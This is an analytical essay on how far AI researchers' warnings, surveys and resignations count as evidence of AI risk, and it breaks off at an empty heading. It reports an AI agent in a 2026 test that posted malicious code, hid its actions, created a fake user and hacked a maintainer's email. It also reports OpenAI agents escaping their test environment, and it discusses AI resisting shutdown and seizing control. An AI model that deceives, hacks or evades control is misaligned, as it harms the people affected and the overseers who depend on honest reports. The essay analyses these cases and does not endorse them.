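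The pause gave biologists time to agree on how to do the forbidden experiments carefully. It revealed little about the danger, since those experiments were the ones most likely to provide answers. Biologists then worked with weakened bacteria in closed laboratories, looked for harm, and relaxed the rules when they found none. AI companies also test systems in closed environments, but weakening a system may remove the abilities that would make it dangerous, so a safe result may be weak evidence about the full-strength version. The biologists had a similar problem with K-12, but they could raise the risk gradually and compare the results with what they knew about natural infections. AI researchers have no natural equivalent to compare with a system more capable than any before it.

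## How the alarm reached AI researchers

The biologists took only three years to get from Pollack's telephone call to a moratorium. By contrast, few AI researchers have feared, for most of their field's history, that machines might take control from people, although that fear is much older than AI research. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and recommended destroying all of them. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012), puts Butler first in a timeline of ideas about dangerous AI.

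AI researchers' warnings are independent evidence of a danger if the researchers found it in their own work. If they took the idea from other people, their agreement adds something only if they checked it.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, gave one of the first warnings from an insider. In a 1951 talk, he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and he expected them to take control at some stage. He drew partly on fiction, citing Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

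Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. It learned by changing how much weight it gave to factors like captured pieces, so its programmer could no longer fully follow how it chose its moves. Wiener warned that a fast machine might also do serious damage before anyone understood what it was doing. He concluded that people who start a process they cannot stop had better be sure they have given the machine the purpose they "really desire". For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine trained on war games might win on points even if the country did not survive.

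AI researchers now call this the alignment problem, the challenge of making a system pursue the goals its makers intended. It can arise even when the machine is no cleverer than its owner, as in Wiener's bottle factory example.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, imagined a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *Technological Singularity*). He thought someone would probably build it before 2000, but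 no one did.

His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he was not asking anyone to stop. But in 1970 he pointed out that people might not be able to switch it off, because it could recommend who should operate it and later replace those operators with robots. He proposed an association to study the problem and hoped that people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

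### The panel at Asilomar

Few working AI researchers appear in the timeline's thirteen entries up to 1993. Three of the entries are Good's, and four begin with a novel, a play or a story. The roboticist Hans Moravec, one of the few researchers included, wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence but that people had little choice except to build them.

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

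Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed that the biologists had faced sudden advances, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing". The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen. One group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The panel still favoured more research on checking what complex systems might do, and foresaw that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to build malicious software that learned.

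The interim report gives only one reason why the panel thought loss of control unlikely, the slow pace of progress. Like the comics publishers' denials, the panel's reassurance was weak evidence of safety. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that because AI researchers' careers and funding depend on their product, they find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe.

### Outsiders with a mailing list

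The panellists found the warnings alarmist and perhaps overhyped, and rejected them. Some years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman wrote that these warnings "came from outside AI".

Many of the ideas came from online discussions. The extropians mailing list, which began in 1991, brought together people who hoped that technology would transform human life. Two writers who later developed ideas from it were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had taught himself about AI and held no university post. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast, and in 2001 he started another list whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to improve itself beyond human level.

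Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that came to focus on the dangers of AI. It dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction. It thought an AI was more likely to harm people through indifference than malice, because people need scarce resources to survive and an AI might use those resources for something else. This extended Wiener's argument about purposes to a machine powerful enough to compete with people.

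Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who became a major donor. In 2014 Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the arguments to a much wider public. By then the worry had funding, organisations and a literature, but still few leading AI researchers shared it.

### Three letters

About five years after the panel, Selman noticed that a "good fraction" of AI researchers now thought progress was speeding up dramatically. After more than fifty years of trying, they had systems that were starting to see and hear. The core ideas behind neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of many connections, dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them. The networks turned out to need far more data and computing power.

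Selman still considered common sense one of the important unknowns. A person who reads that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table. Language models later learned to interpret such sentences correctly too.

These were good reasons to expect powerful AI sooner. They said little about whether anyone could control it.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking researchers to make AI beneficial and avoid "potential pitfalls". Horvitz and Selman signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The letter did not mention extinction, and LeCun has since become one of the best-known critics of the alarm, so we can infer little about what people feared in 2015 from the fact that they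 signed.

In March 2023 the institute published a stronger letter, which called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced a new AI company four months later.

Hinton did not sign, because he did not want to criticise AI companies while he worked for one. In May 2023 he left Google after ten years, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. He was 75 and could afford to retire, so leaving was easier for him than it would have been for a younger colleague. He also said Google had acted responsibly.

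Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argued that these companies had helped make the worry prominent and would benefit if strict rules held back smaller competitors.

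Only surveys can show how widely researchers agree, because the letters show only who was willing to sign. Many signatories of a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) came from outside the field.

### A risk alarm or a moral panic

In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that alarms about technological risk, such as those over nuclear power, work differently from moral panics. The table below compares the AI alarm with both, using the description of Ungar's distinction in *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007).

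| | Moral panic | Risk alarm | AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the blame | A deviant group | Institutions, which pass the blame around | AI companies, which point to their competitors and to China |
| Who starts it | Officials and other powerful people | Ordinary citizens and campaign groups | A few mathematicians, then online communities and donors |
| What experts do | Help powerful people to define the problem | Contradict one another | Contradict one another |
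| Whether observers can judge proportion | Yes, by comparing the claims with the facts | No, because the harm lies in the future | Partly |

The AI alarm looks more like a risk alarm, but it does not fit that category well. In Ungar's account, powerful groups are usually the targets of a risk alarm, whereas some of the most powerful people in the AI industry are giving the warnings themselves.

Cavanagh doubts that the two types are separate. British newspaper stories about the internet between 1995 and 2000 had a classic villain, the paedophile in the chatroom, but also blamed service providers and governments. Computer programmers and the Church of England both commented. The newspapers often wrote about what the internet was about to become rather than how people were using it, which made the stories hard to refute.

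Ungar's claim that nobody can judge whether alarm about a risk is proportionate also goes too far. In 1974 the biologists feared future epidemics, and within a few years they had enough evidence to say that their fear was excessive. People can check a fear about the future if someone states what evidence would count against it.

### How the worried became insiders

As the worry spread to AI researchers, people who already shared it were starting AI companies. The Salon essay *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, by the philosopher Émile Torres, describes many of the connections between these people and the companies.

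Yudkowsky co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there. Hassabis then asked Thiel for money to start an AI company, DeepMind, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. Tallinn invested the next year. Legg had been contributing to Yudkowsky's mailing list for years. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, he called advanced AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

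OpenAI and Anthropic have similar roots. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and co-founded OpenAI later that year. He has since said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in building such AI and was critical in the decision to start the company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million. Many of Anthropic's early employees belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and had long promoted concern about AI.

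Worry could be much more common among AI lab staff than among other graduates simply because worried people are more likely to join. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 computer science graduates are worried about AI. If 20% of the worried graduates and 1% of the rest join frontier labs, the labs hire 100 worried people and 95 others. About half of the labs' staff are then worried, compared with 5% of all the graduates, before any of them has learned anything on the job. These figures are invented, but the effect would be similar whenever worried people are much more likely to apply.

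Claims about consensus have the same problem. Yampolskiy writes of a "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community" and compares people who reject it with those who deny climate change. But people usually join that community because they think AI is dangerous, so we would expect them to agree. Climate scientists did not have to believe in global warming before taking up the subject.

The fact that people already worried about AI chose to join the labs does not show that they are wrong. They might have had good reasons before they joined, and outsiders can read those reasons for themselves. Altman published his warning before OpenAI existed or had a product to sell, which counts against the simplest version of the view that such warnings are promotion. It also means he is not an example of someone who discovered the danger by working in a lab.

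The worried founders probably made the race to build advanced AI start sooner and shaped it, but large companies already had reasons to compete. In his slides, Selman credited some of the faster progress to Google, Facebook and Baidu, whose commercial interest in AI was on an unprecedented scale. Torres's stronger claim, that there would probably be no race without these founders, is therefore doubtful.

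### Andrew Ng on the rewards of warning

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, sat on the 2009 panel and is still a sceptic. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he lists reasons why knowledgeable people might spread fear. Large companies want governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including those who give their models away. Entrepreneurs can impress investors with a product that sounds powerful enough to destroy the world. Warning people attracts attention with little effort and lets those who do it present themselves as saviours. New rules also create business for anyone who sells help with compliance.

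Ng also describes how a sincere person might drift into making stronger warnings. Someone says something mildly worrying, gets praise for it, and says something stronger. After a few rounds, the wish to stay consistent makes it hard to go back. This would produce alarm without new evidence or deliberate lying.

Ng adds that an individual's motives are hard to guess and that he would rather argue about policies on their merits. He openly says that he has a stake too, because he strongly supports open-source AI, which strict rules could limit.

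His account explains some cases better than others. In 2023 Hinton had just left an AI company and had none to promote. The wish to stay consistent should have held him back, since he had spent his career trying to make neural networks more capable. Attention may have encouraged him afterwards, and the wish to stay consistent may now make it harder for him to change his mind again. His first public warning is therefore better evidence than his later ones.

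### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. In 2023 he gave two technical reasons for changing his mind.

One of Hinton's arguments concerned how much a network can learn. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton estimated that the largest language models had about a trillion, yet they seemed to store far more facts than any one person knows. He inferred that their method of learning might be better than the brain's at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections. This comparison omits that a language model is trained on vastly more text than any person could read. A child learns to talk from far fewer words, so the brain is still much better at learning from little data.

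Hinton's other reason was that identical copies of a digital network can share what they learn. A thousand copies can each train on different material and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains from what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences, because no two brains are wired alike. Machines have this advantage regardless of how the brain learns.

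Hinton also argued that a system with almost any goal would find it useful to gain more control, since control helps with most goals.

Bengio made a similar change after using ChatGPT. He had expected human-level AI to take anywhere from a few decades to a century, but he shortened this to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He reasoned that brains are biological machines, so artificial machines could in principle match them. A computer that could learn as well as a person would also have a computer's speed and memory, so it would soon overtake people. If its makers had trained it to seek rewards, it might find that the surest way to get them was to seize control of the reward system and stop anyone from taking it back. Bengio had heard such arguments for years without acting on them. He later wrote that it is painful for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great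 harm.

Much of this is about how soon powerful AI will arrive, which Hinton and Bengio were well placed to judge. Their arguments about control were older and had come largely from other people. Good had described a machine that made sure nobody could switch it off, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about machines that seek power and resources. But Hinton and Bengio knew of the worry, gave it little weight for years, and took it up when the technology improved faster than they had expected. Their warnings are therefore partly independent evidence for the argument about control, and much better evidence about the pace of progress.

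Selection into the labs cannot explain their views, because both started working on neural networks decades before the alarm and hoped the work would succeed. Another kind of selection may explain why they are so well known, since the press is more likely to cover a famous scientist who turns against his own invention than one who remains calm. Some people have moved towards scepticism instead. Yampolskiy notes that Oren Etzioni, a sceptic who sat on the 2009 panel, was an early leader in AI safety.

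Hinton and Bengio are not fully independent of each other either. They had been colleagues for many years and reacted to the same few systems in the same spring. LeCun knew them both and understood the technology as well as they did, but he was not persuaded. Evidently, neither expertise in neural networks nor friendship with worried researchers settles the question.

### Toronto, November 2026

Hinton repeated his warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told the audience he and his peers had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

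He then introduced Paul Christiano, who had taken the opposite route, worrying about AI before he became an insider. According to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026), Christiano has written and spoken about alignment for more than a decade. As an early researcher at OpenAI, he developed a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The committee that nominates the lecturers includes Hinton and Legg, so worried people also help decide who gets heard.

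Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later he put the risk over the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

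His forecast has a date, which makes it easier to check than most warnings about AI. But if nothing has happened by November 2029, that will be only modest evidence against him, because even at his most pessimistic he gave that outcome about an even chance.

Christiano also had evidence that Turing and Wiener lacked, from the behavior of a working AI agent. Earlier in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude a challenge, and the agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete it. When people got in the way, it hid what it had done, created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable, and hacked the email account of the person who maintained the code. This shows that an AI agent can deceive people and break into their accounts without anyone telling it to. But the agent was carrying out the task people had given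 it, like the machine in Wiener's bottle factory, so the incident does not show that it wanted power for itself.

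## What surveys of AI researchers show

Famous researchers such as Hinton and Christiano may not be typical of their field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes the newest evidence about the rest, a survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

Tech Brew (2025) reported that in an earlier survey by University College London (UCL), about four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. Opposing maximum speed is a milder position than wanting to slow down, so more people should hold it. But a majority in the 2026 survey wanted to slow down, which suggests that opinion has shifted, unless the two surveys reached very different people.

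Neither result shows how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Some may want to slow down because they expect AI to kill everyone, and others because they think even a 1% chance is too high.

### The 2023 estimates of extinction

The most quoted probabilities date from October 2023, before AI agents could do much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked some of the researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

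The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 40 and 90%. Their median is 5%, but the two highest answers raise the mean to 16.3%. In the real survey, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Because the researchers disagreed so widely, it would be misleading to call the 5% median the field's view.

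Some people in the news give estimates far higher than the typical survey answer. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Only about one in twenty of the 2023 respondents gave a figure above 70%, and their question had no three-year limit.

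The views of Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, are closer to those of other researchers. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to the science writer Philip Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, though the questions did not set Hubinger's ten-year deadline. On these figures, a large part of the field agrees with well-known warners that the risk is serious. Very few researchers in 2023 agreed with those who think catastrophe is both likely and near, and nobody has repeated the question on the same scale since.

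### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broad question. These medians are inconsistent, because the broad question covers every disaster that the narrow one does. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. A third group answered the broad question limited to the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%.

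Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are even more sensitive to wording. Researchers' median date for the "full automation of labor" was more than 69 years later than their median date for human-level machine intelligence, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Yet a machine that could match people at their work could presumably do their jobs.

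Researchers' forecasts also changed quickly. In 2022 the median researcher gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060, but a year later the date was 2047. ChatGPT had come out in between, so researchers may have been responding sensibly to new evidence. Still, a 13-year shift in one year shows that the earlier forecast did not have a firm basis.

### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

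Researchers at UCL asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers by hand, found that only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) and hype about AI (5.1%) all came up more often.

Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype about extinction. It does show that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it does not contradict the 2023 survey, because researchers can think it is possible without naming it as their main worry. A researcher who thinks that AI-assisted fraud is certain and extinction 5% likely could easily name fraud, which is already hurting people they know. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths, which would outweigh almost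 everything else on the list, but few people choose their main worry this way.

Both methods misrepresent what people think. An open question misses any concern that isn't the respondent's main one. Asking for the probability of extinction makes people give a number even if they have never considered the matter, and some may answer "5%" just to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The UCL count also depends on the boundaries between categories. In the same survey, 4.0% of answers were about aligning or controlling AI, and 1.0% were about people losing power or purpose to it. Together with the answers about existential risk, these make up at most 8.4% of the total, because some answers fell into more than one category.

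Karanam found that about the same share of researchers in industry and in universities named existential risk. On the promotion reading, university researchers should be less alarmed because they have nothing to sell, but they were not. If the credibility reading implies that company researchers should be more alarmed because they see more, the result doesn't support that reading either. But "industry" covers AI researchers at all companies, most of whom never see an unreleased frontier model, so the comparison is a weak test of either reading.

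### What counts as a catastrophe

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts thought 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. They expected five risks to stay above 10% even with practical precautions.

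The experts who gave these numbers were judging smaller disasters, although the numbers look much worse than a 5% chance with no deadline. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage in 2005. Humanity would survive a cyberattack on that scale, though it would be terrible.

The estimates still seem high. If the risks were independent, 18 of them at 10% and six at 5% would give an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. But the categories overlap, so the total implied by the answers is lower, though it cannot be below 21.5%. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can pull up. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise what experts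 believe and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies.

Reading other people's reasons helps experts correct misunderstandings. It also makes their final answers less independent, so 272 experts who have done this provide less evidence than 272 who reached their views alone.

### Who answered

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the 2023 survey, emailed 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 15% of them. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried researchers are. For example, if 45% of respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance, and such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the share among all the researchers contacted would be about 29%, which is still large.

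Grace and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing response rates across groups of researchers. But even if every group replied at the same rate, the more worried members of each group could have been more likely to reply.

Thomas Dietterich, a prominent sceptic and former president of the AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argued that simply asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence.

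The surveys are also biased in the other direction, because anyone who thought AI too dangerous to work on would have chosen another career and would not have received the survey invitation. Kestin and Soares suggest that people who do choose AI may tend to underestimate its dangers.

A study by Nate Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Soares, who thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, gave a talk at Harvard in March 2026, and the two surveyed the audience before and after it. They used nearly the same question as the 2023 survey, but told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate was about 50% before the talk and about 70% afterwards. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who did not.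 Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates after the talk and none raised them, but ten people are too few to support any conclusion.

In a forecasting tournament, experts on AI and other dangers gave risk estimates about ten times as high as those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Superforecasters may be better at avoiding exaggeration, but the experts may also know something that superforecasters don't.

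Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' had, with a median of 10% and nine in ten between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were trained on much the same texts, probably including the published surveys, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

### What building AI qualifies people to judge

Ball objects to journalists' assumption that the makers of AI must know best. In another article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he accepts that most of those who warn are sincere, but thinks their work in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI agents that had hacked other companies. Ball replies that he could have made up the same story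 without any inside knowledge. He also says Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air".

Ball gives examples of eminent people who went beyond their expertise. Hinton makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. Hassabis has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which Ball says leaves drug developers staring into the distance. Hassabis's forecast is a useful example because it is hopeful. Anyone who doubts that a Nobel Prize qualifies him to make it has the same reason to doubt that Hinton's prize qualifies him to predict the end of humanity.

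Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, questions whether expertise in AI exists at all. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend products and generate text. In a talk described by the newsletter AI Humanist, she urged her audience to "resist the hierarchy of expertise" that puts computer science on top.

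Her point weakens the large surveys, because someone who has published on image recognition may know little more than a well-read outsider about whether a language model would deceive its makers. It weakens the warnings from frontier labs less, because those are mostly about one family of systems that the people giving the warnings work on every day.

Political scientists and historians know more than AI researchers about how governments and armies behave. But nobody has studied a society that contains machines more capable than people, so no profession has a record of predicting what happens in one. That is as much a reason to discount the AI researchers who answered 0% as those who answered 50%. The danger remains uncertain, and people who call the fears fantasies also need evidence.

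The builders' best defense is that they see what the systems can do, and how they fail, before anyone else. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment only when the company disclosed it. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company employees. She wrote that her tests show AI agents finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software. A linguist or a science writer could not have learned this from social analysis alone.

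Once such facts are public, though, other people can interpret them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. She thinks the operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. On this account, ordinary security failed. This is only partly reassuring, because the operators of a more capable system might not be paying attention either.

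### Yann LeCun's disagreement

The builders also disagree among themselves, and Yann LeCun's case against the alarm is partly technical. He has long argued that language models understand the physical world poorly and cannot plan well, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. This question falls within his expertise and Hinton's. The claim about planning becomes harder to defend as AI agents take on longer tasks.

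LeCun also argued, with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In their view, people have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for status, and engineers have no need to build it into a machine. Hinton's argument that control is useful for almost any goal does not depend on that instinct.

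LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether a system trained to pursue goals will seek power without being asked to. Experiments on today's models can provide some evidence, but neither man's work on how networks learn settles the question. Someone who cites Hinton and Bengio as authorities has to explain why the view of LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, should count for less, and that explanation has to rest on his arguments rather than on prizes.

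### How well researchers have predicted progress

Old forecasts offer a partial test of what AI researchers know. In the 2022 tournament where specialists and superforecasters disagreed about extinction, participants also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median AI expert said 2030, according to *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

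Both groups predicted too late a date, the experts by about five years and the superforecasters by about ten. A single question about mathematics is a narrow test, but the result suggests that working in the field helped people foresee its progress.

Some people who fear catastrophe have forecast progress more accurately. The research organization Epoch AI examined predictions for 2025 by a group made up largely of junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. If fear had led them to exaggerate what AI could do, their forecasts should have been too high.

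Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2030 from experts and 2028 from superforecasters. The public's median was 2037. Superforecasters seem to have learned from their earlier mistakes, and the experts' advantage may not last. Stephanie Chan, another signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that its speed keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions.

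Being good at forecasting AI progress does not make researchers good at forecasting catastrophe. Researchers who forecast test scores find out within months whether they were right and can adjust, but they can't get this feedback on forecasts of extinction. For a catastrophe to happen, a capable system must also do something disastrous, or someone must use it to cause a disaster, and the safeguards must fail.

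Two researchers could both think there is a 90% chance that AI will surpass people by 2030, but disagree about whether such an AI would escape control with disastrous results. If one put the chance of that at 50% and the other at 1%, their estimates of catastrophe would be 45% and 0.9%. Until such an AI exists, they could still make the same forecasts about every test and so have the same track record. Franck's committee, too, was better at forecasting other countries' bombs than at forecasting nuclear war.

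The record undermines the AAAI panel's reason for calm in 2009, which was that progress was slow. Anyone who still thinks loss of control is unlikely needs a different reason, such as LeCun's argument about motives.

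## AI company staff who resign or sign letters

Some employees of AI companies have gone further than answering a survey about extinction, which takes a few minutes and commits nobody to anything. Since 2024, several have resigned in protest, two of whom lost or risked losing company shares, and more than a thousand have signed public letters about the technology they build.

### What a sacrifice is evidence of

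Resigning means giving up a job, so it is stronger evidence that someone believes a warning than signing a letter with nothing to lose. Comparing the likelihood ratios for the two acts gives an idea of how much stronger. Each ratio is how many times more likely a person is to resign, or to sign, if they believe the warning than if they don't.

Suppose, as before, that 60% of insiders would believe in the danger if it were real, and 30% if it were not. Suppose too that half the believers would sign a public statement if signing had no drawbacks for them, and that a fifth of the nonbelievers would also sign, to please a manager or promote the company. An employee picked at random would then sign 38% of the time if the danger were real and 29% of the time if it were not. The ratio is about 1.3, so that employee's signature would raise a 10% probability of danger to about 13%.

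If signing meant giving up so much money that only staff who believed the warning signed, the ratio would be 2 and the probability about 18%. For the ratio to rise further, the staff's beliefs would have to depend more on whether the danger was real, which requires private knowledge of the danger or sound reasoning about it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and threatened in its paperwork to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times put his shares at about $1.7 million, and he said they made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

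Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. After Vox published OpenAI's exit terms in May 2024, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the threat to cancel equity, that OpenAI had never carried it out, and that the company would drop it. But Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity when he refused the terms, so his refusal was still a costly signal.

He also gave reporters facts they could check, including the exit terms. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first and later confirmed it. This is good evidence that a company skipped a safety step under commercial pressure, but only indirect evidence for his forecast of a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

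### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen were from OpenAI. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The signatories mentioned extinction, but they wrote mainly about why outsiders hear so few specifics. AI companies, they argued, know a great deal about their systems' abilities and risks that they have little obligation to share. Laws to protect whistleblowers mostly cover people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to do four things:

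- stop enforcing promises not to criticise them over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
- allow open criticism
- refrain from punishing people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed

OpenAI had conceded part of the signatories' complaint a few weeks earlier by dropping its threat to departing staff. In 2025 California passed a law protecting some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks. The signatories were therefore largely right about the obstacles to speaking, but this is no evidence either way about whether what people could not say was alarming.

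### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

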